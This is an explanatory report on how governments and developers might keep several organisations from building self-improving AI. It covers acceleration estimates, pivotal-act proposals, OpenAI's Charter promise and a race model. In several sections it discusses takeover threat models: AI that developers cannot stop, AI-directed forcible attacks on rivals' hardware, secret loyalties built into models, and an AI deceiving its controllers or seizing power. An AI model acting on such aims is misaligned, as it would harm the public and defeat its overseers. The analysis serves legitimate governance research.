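# How to keep several organisations from building self-improving AI: the governance options

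## Why a second or third builder matters

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to help build the next ones. The work consists of thinking up changes to a model, writing the code for them, running experiments and checking the results. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so an AI system could in principle do it too. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves have since proposed ways to control such a process, from voluntary pauses to treaties.

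Most of these proposals have to account for more than one builder. Several frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the best existing capability, are doing similar work: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese companies some way behind. A rule that binds only the first developer to build self-improving AI does little to constrain another that builds it four months later.

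### Self-improvement and decisive advantage

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI doing the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. People use the term for very different stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it broadly, as AI speeding up the development of future AI systems. By that definition, RSI has already begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. No developer claims to have reached that last stage, "full" RSI.

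Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates AI's role in its research on a scale from AL0 to AL5, which Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from start to finish on a high-level instruction, and a person oversees it. At AL5, it works alone. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and put no area of it at AL5. These are the company's own ratings, and the industry has no standard method that others could use to repeat them.

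The other term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to let it dominate the world. According to chapter 5, whether a project gains one depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman, and on how far apart in time the competing projects are. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has started. If it takes decades, no project is likely to get far ahead of the others. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

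Bostrom also considers whether a leader would use such an advantage. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. During those 49 months the Americans may have had a decisive advantage or been close to one, but they did not use it to take over the world.

### From one builder to several

The problem that a second builder poses comes in four steps.

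1. One developer gets the loop going. Its AI does most of the research, and its progress speeds up.
2. Others follow. The delay is the catch-up interval, and there is little reason to expect a long one: the followers already work on similar methods, recruit from the same pool of people and now know that the thing can be done.
3. Each further builder is another chance of an unsafe system, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions and that they cannot reliably correct or stop.
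4. Everyone hurries. The leader wants to stay ahead, the followers want to close the gap, and both have a reason to test less.

If each builder independently ran a 10% risk of producing an unsafe system (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one such system would be 10% with one builder, 19% with two and 27% with three. In practice the risks are not independent. Developers who train models in similar ways may fail for the same reasons, so one developer's success in building a safe system would be some evidence that the next will succeed too. But a later builder may have less money or patience for safety work than the first. The risk for any one builder is unknown, but there is no good reason to assume it is negligible. OpenAI itself says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road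 to self-improving AI* (2026).

Rivals give the leader a reason to hurry. If it has a four-month lead and spends one month on extra tests, it gives up a quarter of that lead. If its research is running at ten times the ordinary pace, it also gives up ten months' worth of ordinary progress. Caution therefore means giving up more progress just as the systems are becoming more dangerous, an effect that game theorists have tried to model. Some people conclude that the first builder should use its lead to stop everyone else from building such systems, which writers on AI risk call a pivotal act.

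### What a four-month lead is worth

If the leader's research runs at *k* times the ordinary pace and the next developer needs *L* months to start its own self-improvement loop, the leader makes *k* × *L* months of ordinary progress before then. If the next developer needs four months, a speed-up of 2, 5 or 10 gives the leader 8, 20 or 40 months of ordinary progress. The table also covers a shorter and a longer interval.

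| Catch-up interval | Research at 2× | Research at 5× | Research at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months of progress | 10 | 20 |
| 4 months | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| 7 months | 14 | 35 | 70 |

The leader would have made four months of progress in four months without any speed-up, so the loop accounts for 4, 16 or 36 months of the middle row. The gap stops growing once the follower's loop runs at the same speed. The follower is still four months behind by the calendar, but four months now brings far more progress than before. If better AI also raises the speed-up, the gap keeps widening.

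This leaves out several limits on the leader's pace. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a leader working ten times as fast uses them up ten times as fast. Experiments need compute (the computing power for training and running AI), and researchers don't get more chips by working faster. AI also speeds up some tasks more than others. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes, and if a fifth does, the limit is five times. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI names both compute and hard-to-automate tasks as possible constraints.

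The follower also has shortcuts. Anyone who steals the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the leader's system that same day. A rival can also learn from staff who change jobs or from the answers of a released model. The makers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, also follow some way behind the frontier. The large developers all use AI in their research already, so the follower may move faster than the ordinary pace that the calculation assumes until its loop starts. At 1.5 times that pace, it would do six months of work in four.

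### How much AI speeds up research so far

The best outside evidence on the speed-up comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed the company's researchers. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

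METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes*, 2026). The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without the help of AI.

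The finding depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including the internal models rules out that reading.

The estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR says its figure may instead be too low, partly because further automation could speed up progress again. It expected no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

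The larger difficulty is that Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give others a road map for going faster. That worry is reasonable, and it bears on the catch-up interval. If merely describing the methods would help rivals, then part of Anthropic's lead consists of secrets, and outside scrutiny puts some of that lead at risk. But the company's own publications are a poor substitute for that scrutiny. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with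 the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

Much larger numbers also circulate. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own gain from the best internal model at around 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and even if they are right they do not mean that the company advances 12 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

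Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the two contributed equally in the past and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter about equally and the supply of compute for experiments does not accelerate, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra ends up at perhaps 10 times, while stressing how uncertain this is. On these assumptions, a report of tenfold gains for researchers belongs in the 2× column of the table above.

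Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to Cotra, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic told investors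 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The company made the filing public on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. That seems plausible but not certain, because METR's range goes as low as 1.3 and its main comparison is with one fixed 19-month period, which may not include the fastest earlier rate. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy (full statement in ETV Bharat, 2026).

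OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic, but about a different quantity. It estimates how often its coding agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks, complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

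OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The ideas still come mainly from people. OpenAI's researchers in charge of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

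Finishing more tasks does not necessarily mean faster progress overall. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures since late 2024. That is 17% faster, far from a doubling, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

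### The case that real research is slower

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that people who expect full RSI soon have relied too much on benchmarks. A popular measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research. At an 80% success rate, the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give lengths 33 and 41 times as great. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the lengths by a factor of more than a hundred.

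A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, as Naam grants, so exponential growth could close it within a few years. He replies that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts require, so the gap is widening. METR's evaluators don't share his view of the trend, but they also see a measurement problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

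Naam's figures and OpenAI's are compatible. An agent can finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks and still meet the stricter standard of reliability only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. That 15-minute limit is a serious objection to the idea that AI will soon run long research projects without people, and so to early dates for full RSI. It weakens METR's estimate less, because METR heard at Anthropic that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, not working alone. A researcher who checks the results can get plenty of use out of an agent that fails half the time.

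Naam makes a stronger point when he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR disagrees about the main cause, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

### How far behind the next builder is

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capabilities index, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The average corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

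The gap among the American developers looks shorter, and Naam's figures allow a rough estimate. Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, and a rise of about five points has gone with one doubling of the task length that models manage at 80% success, so task length doubles every four months or so. Going from Google's nine minutes to OpenAI's 16 is a little less than one doubling, or three to four months. This estimate is crude because the two companies measured different work and Naam adjusted OpenAI's number upwards. The gap would also be longer if, as he argues, real tasks lengthen more slowly than benchmark tasks. The order of the companies can change too. In Naam's view, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration consisted of catching up with the frontier.

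Released models are also a poor guide to who is ahead. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, one finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. None was on sale when METR published in early November. Anyone judging Anthropic by its products could have placed it up to four months behind its real position. That is the full length of the catch-up interval in the example, so a rival or a government might not notice that the interval had begun.

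Researchers also disagree about whether any such lead would become decisive. The economist Robin Hanson, debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that innovation comes in many small pieces from many firms that trade with and copy one another, so no single project is likely to outgrow all the others combined. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new capabilities change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, which tends to take decades.

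At the speed-up that METR estimates, the doubters have the stronger case. Four months at double pace produce eight months of ordinary progress, roughly the gap between OpenAI's agents of March 2026 and those of October. That lead is worth a lot of money but would hardly let its holder dominate the world. The doubters' case would be weaker at a tenfold speed-up, when four months would produce forty months of progress, roughly the gap between GPT-4, the strongest model available in mid-2023, and the models of November 2026. The first builder could use a lead that size for some purposes, such as breaking into computer networks, without waiting for industry to adopt anything. No one has measured a speed-up close to ten, and obstacles that the arithmetic leaves out may well prevent one. But if the lead is not decisive, the first builder cannot keep others from building self-improving AI, and a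 second and third builder will follow, each with its own chance of producing an unsafe system.

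## The proposal that the first developer stop all others

If other developers will follow the first, and any of them might build an unsafe system, the first could try to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) that the first project to build a safe AGI must use it for a pivotal act. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. A pivotal act is a single action that permanently changes the strategic situation, above all by preventing everyone else from building a dangerous system.

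*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is narrow because people can argue that almost anything has some effect on the risk from AI. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which red aces are safe superintelligences (systems far beyond human ability) and black aces are disastrous ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is welcome but not pivotal. A joker that keeps any ace from ever coming up would have an enormous effect, though not necessarily a good one.

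Most of the dispute over pivotal acts is about stopping rivals, but some pivotal acts would leave rivals free to carry on. In one of Arbital's examples, the developers use a limited AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would get about 27 years of thinking time per day to work on AI safety.

### Yudkowsky's premises

The argument runs as follows.

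1. Others will soon be able to build the same thing. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their methods and publishing them. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leader can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others can too.
2. Some of them will build it unsafely, and one is enough. Yudkowsky thinks alignment, the task of making an AI pursue what its developers intend, is so hard that a superhuman system will almost certainly kill everyone if developers rely on present methods. Nobody gets a second try.
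3. Persuasion will not stop them all. In 2022 some large AI laboratories had leaders who openly scorned the whole concern. Even an agreement among all the large developers would only buy time, because smaller ones would become able to do the same, unless progress in both chips and software stopped all over the world.
4. A safe but weak system does not help, because it leaves the others free to go on. Yudkowsky knows of no action that would stop them and that a harmlessly weak AI could perform.
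5. The first project therefore has to stop the rest with a powerful system of its own, while it has few competitors or none.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which microscopic machines find and destroy the graphics processing units that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this. He chose it because it would take slightly more power than he thinks the task requires, and because he thinks every real candidate is politically unmentionable.

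A system that could stop all other developers could also kill everyone, as Yudkowsky himself stresses, and its developers would have to get it right on the first serious attempt. He would settle for a system that does the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he did not think developers were on course to achieve even that. He offers no safe way for the first project to do what he says it must.

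Few critics dispute Yudkowsky's claim that others will follow, and today's American developers do catch up with one another within a few months. It is less clear that one unsafe system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects safe AI systems to reduce the danger in many ways, none of which has to be pivotal. They can advance alignment research and demonstrate the risk to people who doubt it. They can also use up the "free energy", the untapped opportunities that an unsafe system would otherwise use to grow explosively. An unsafe system would then emerge in a world that already had strong AI.

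That hope depends on gradual progress and on defence keeping up with attack. It may fail where an attacker needs to succeed only once, for instance with an engineered disease. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act". The new term leaves open what form the protection takes, but any form would still need an aligned AI powerful enough to provide it.

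### Critch on planning to use force

The AI researcher Andrew Critch disputes the premise that persuasion will fail. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), published two months before *AGI Ruin*, answers a version of the argument that he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom he says were serious. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he does not think it follows that the first developer should destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. The outsiders can then help to bring in regulation.

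His case is mostly about the years before any pivotal act. He imagines a developer that intends to shut the others down by force, and he counts hacking, tiny robots that wreck chips, AI-written mass media campaigns, and threats as force.

Such a developer has to hire people who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These employees will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. Trust inside the company also suffers as it grows, because colleagues know one another less well, people leave for competitors, and a new employee with ordinary doubts starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. In a follow-up in June, Critch added that the chief executive has reason to worry too, because an employee who is willing to attack other companies for the greater good might walk out with the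 system on a thumb drive and use it against their own company.

Rivals will hear of the plan, if only from people who change jobs. They will then have more reason to hurry, because the winner will control the future and apply its own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Critch expects this fear to make them take more risks. If he is right, the plan also shortens the first developer's lead, which it needs to succeed.

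The plan also affects the team's judgement once they have a powerful system. They will feel pressure to use it immediately, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down. After preparing for that moment for years, they may find it hard to admit that the system needs more tests.

These are all predictions, and Critch cites no company that tried the plan. He notes with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. His prediction about rivals is the most convincing, because they only have to believe that the plan exists. The effects inside the company are less certain, because armed forces and intelligence agencies also recruit for hostile work and many of them stay cohesive.

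Critch still thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware by force in an emergency, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. These could be used against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against a country that was building AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning such attacks, because they compete with the people they would attack, and if they let an AI direct the attack, it might be deceiving them.

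Critch originally wanted "legitimate" regulatory efforts to do the enforcing. After a commenter objected that officials can use that word to dismiss whatever they dislike, he changed it to efforts with "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording makes it clearer that the enforcers' authority comes from the agreement of many parties, but it does not specify how many are enough.

### Pivotal processes

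In his June follow-up, Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, which he calls a pivotal outcome. His example is an "immune system" against rogue AI, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that disable any equipment on which such an AI appears to be running. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each contributed a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them on their own territory.

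He considers the process safer because it can go ahead piece by piece, without having to change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is more practical because nobody has to run an organisation that frightens everyone else, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky answered that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such measure is. The challenge is fair, because sharing enforcement among forty governments does not make it gentler for a country that refuses inspection. But sharing it does mean that more people have agreed to it in advance and more of them can call it off halfway, and Yudkowsky's questions do not address either advantage.

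Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected that every additional participant adds delay and another point of failure. Careful developers will already be slower than careless ones, so further delay could leave them without enough time. He compared this with the early months of COVID-19, when American regulators held back tests. This prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Bensinger estimated that if anything saves humanity, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. One of his opponents gave much the same figure for pivotal acts. Neither derived his figure from anything, so the estimates mainly show how much the two camps disagreed.

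### Is a unilateral attempt likelier to succeed?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Critch's first post that it lists the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. He thinks that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after rivals react. As evidence against acting together, he cites gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Despite many proposals for a ban and many frightening demonstrations, there was still no ban by 2022. AI should be harder to restrict, because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it.

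Wentworth's "multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least a hundred, so a joint attempt could have at most a 1% chance of working even if a unilateral one were certain to work. A unilateral attempt is far from certain, because the developer must get far enough ahead, its system must be safe, the act must reach every rival, and the result must last. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it (an illustrative figure), the attempt has about a 6% chance of success. For Wentworth to be right, the joint route would then need to have less than a 0.07% chance.

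By Yudkowsky's own account, the largest obstacle is making the system safe. A unilateral act requires a powerful, aligned system, so anyone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless must think the same of the act. States that agree to halt development before anyone builds such a system do not need one. Christiano grants that this kind of coordination has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller, but he still thinks it is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive.

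Reaching every rival would be hard too. One commenter cited Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It attacked a single kind of machine that its makers knew in detail. It probably took two states to build, yet it destroyed only perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to hit almost everything, including computers with no internet connection and spare chips in storage. If the AI designed new machines to do this, someone would still have to make them. The commenter put the usual wait for electronic components at 12 to 15 weeks, which would use up most of a four-month lead. A superhuman system might find a quicker way, but it could not remove every manufacturing delay.

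The result also would not last by itself. Governments would treat the company as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. A participant who took Wentworth's side conceded that destroying all GPUs once would not be pivotal unless something also prevented the production of new ones. The developer would therefore have to hold off several armies and keep policing the world's industry, or win governments over, which would show that persuasion can work.

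Wentworth is right that Critch never makes the comparison, and the record of international bans is not encouraging. But Wentworth's factor of a hundred is unsupported, and the obstacles to acting alone make it implausible.

Another commenter defended a weaker rule, that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but a well-meaning developer that finds itself able to perform one should do so. The commenter reasoned that the developer's ability to act would show that regulation had failed to prevent such systems. This rule avoids some of the damage Critch describes, because no one recruits or plans for the act. But if developers generally accepted it, each would expect the leader to follow it, and they would fear one another again. Yudkowsky himself has since called for an international halt, which a draft treaty from MIRI is meant to bring about.

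### The power to stop everyone

A successful pivotal act would create another problem. Christiano points out that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. States would be right to see such a company as a threat to their existence.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, explains how such power could escape control. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. AI systems that surpassed human experts could replace these people and be loyal to one leader. The leader of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would pass it on to the systems they designed, eventually including some that controlled weapons. And a few people could keep to themselves the best AI for cyberattacks, weapons development, strategy and persuasion.

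A developer would need much the same capabilities for a pivotal act as for a coup. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if only one project is building frontier AI, and a pivotal act that stops all rivals would leave only one. A group that seized power in the leading country might then take control of the rest of the world and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Arbital's more peaceful example has the same problem, because whoever owned fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would have a staff that no government could match.

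This objection disputes the value of the result, not Yudkowsky's premises. He answers that people can survive a dictatorship, and he counts any outcome with survivors as a success. That answer is persuasive if the alternative is near-certain extinction, but much less so to someone who puts the risk from later builders at 10% and would be accepting unaccountable rule to avoid it.

The two dangers can also occur together. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor notes that people who seize power with AI's help have to trust it, because they cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI system with its own aims could then take the power for itself. Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with several independent parties. A developer secretly planning a pivotal act could hardly share its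 capabilities without revealing the plan.

### A collective pivotal act

A collective pivotal act has the same result, but a coalition or public institution decides on it and carries it out. Unlike a gradual process, it takes effect everywhere through one decision.

Suppose a company has a system in January that can do AI research by itself, and its nearest rival won't have one until July. The company could tell its system to disable every rival's data centre. It could instead hand the system to a coalition of states with nearly all the large data centres and chip factories on their territory. The coalition would order a halt to training stronger systems and use the company's system to look for hidden projects. Or the company could show governments what it has built and leave them to respond. One might introduce licences and another might track chips, and after some years their combined rules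 might halt the training of stronger systems.

| | The company acts alone | A coalition enforces a halt | A gradual process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The company's leaders | The member governments, jointly | Each institution, for its own part |
| Who carries it out? | The company's AI system | The members' agencies, with help from the system | Many regulators and companies |
| Who can reverse it? | The company, if anyone | The members, jointly | Each institution, for its own part |

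A single government that took over the system and used it in secret should be classed with the company, because everyone else would be just as surprised and frightened. Even a coalition represents only its members, and a developer in a country outside it faces the same force as before. The claim to broad consent therefore depends on which countries join.

The coalition's main advantage is in enforcing the halt. A government can send inspectors to close a chip factory in its own country, while a foreign company would need something like Yudkowsky's microscopic machines. A coalition that included the main chip-making and AI-developing states might therefore enforce the halt with a much weaker and safer AI, or with none. This undercuts the premise that only a dangerously powerful system can do this, but only if those states can be brought to join, which Yudkowsky doubts. The company also has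 to give up control of its system completely. If it keeps a copy, or if the system remains secretly loyal to it, the coalition has only lent its authority to a unilateral act. The members would need their own experts to examine the system before they used it.

If any member can leave the halt and resume training at will, the others cannot rely on it, and it hardly counts as a pivotal act. But if nobody can end the halt, the members have set up a permanent world authority over computing. Arbital lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act. One compromise could be a halt that lapses unless a large majority renews it, with a safeguard that prevents any one member from operating the system alone.

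They would also have little time, because the six months have to cover the negotiations, the examination of the system and the start of enforcement. The states would need to settle most of the rules beforehand, and the developers would need to promise to hand over their systems before they knew which of them would be ahead. Once a company has the lead, it has much more to lose by keeping that promise.

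## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival

In its Charter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise before anyone knew which developer would be ahead. It explained that it feared a late race towards AGI in which nobody has time for safety.

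Keeping the promise would remove one builder without any force, because the company would leave the race by choice.

### The conditions

OpenAI names no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously. It defines neither condition. Its managers would be judging a company they compete with for customers, staff and money, and they could keep competing if they decided that the rival fell short.

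The rival must also be close to AGI. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Estimating that chance requires judgement, and much of the evidence would be inside the rival company. An outsider could miss unreleased models, for example, such as Anthropic's three in 2026.

The two-year horizon is also a problem because it suits a race with one clear leader, and the leading American companies are only months apart. If OpenAI is four months behind a rival, its own chance of reaching AGI within two years will pass 50% about four months after the rival's does. From then on, both companies meet the test, and OpenAI could argue that the rival has not come close "before we do".

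OpenAI leaves the form of assistance to "case-by-case agreements". At the least, it would have to stop training models that compete with the rival's, though it might keep selling its existing ones. It could also lend the rival staff and computing power, hand over its safety research or model weights, or merge with it. If OpenAI only stopped competing, its researchers could leave for a third company and speed up its work. A merger would keep more of them together and give the joint project a longer lead, which it could use for tests, but competition law might prevent this.

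### Why fewer racers might help

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

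A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 2, the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own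 choice, the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability (*x*) and the case in which teams know everyone's. In the table, *q* = *en* − *e* + 1, and Δ is the best team's lead in capability over the second-best.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
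| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x / q | 1 − µn / ((n + 1)q) if µ < q; otherwise qⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)); if µ ≥ e, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Take five teams with *µ* = 2 and full enmity. If they know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If two of them merge, the remaining four choose 2/4 and the chance falls to 50%. The formulas give these results for *µ* = 2:

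| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

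Lower enmity always reduces the risk. When teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, even if none of them left the race.

Less intuitively, Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. If everyone knows, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own further, so the winner is unsafe when the second team is close behind. This complicates OpenAI's promise, because the company can apply its test only if it knows how far the rival has got. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder.

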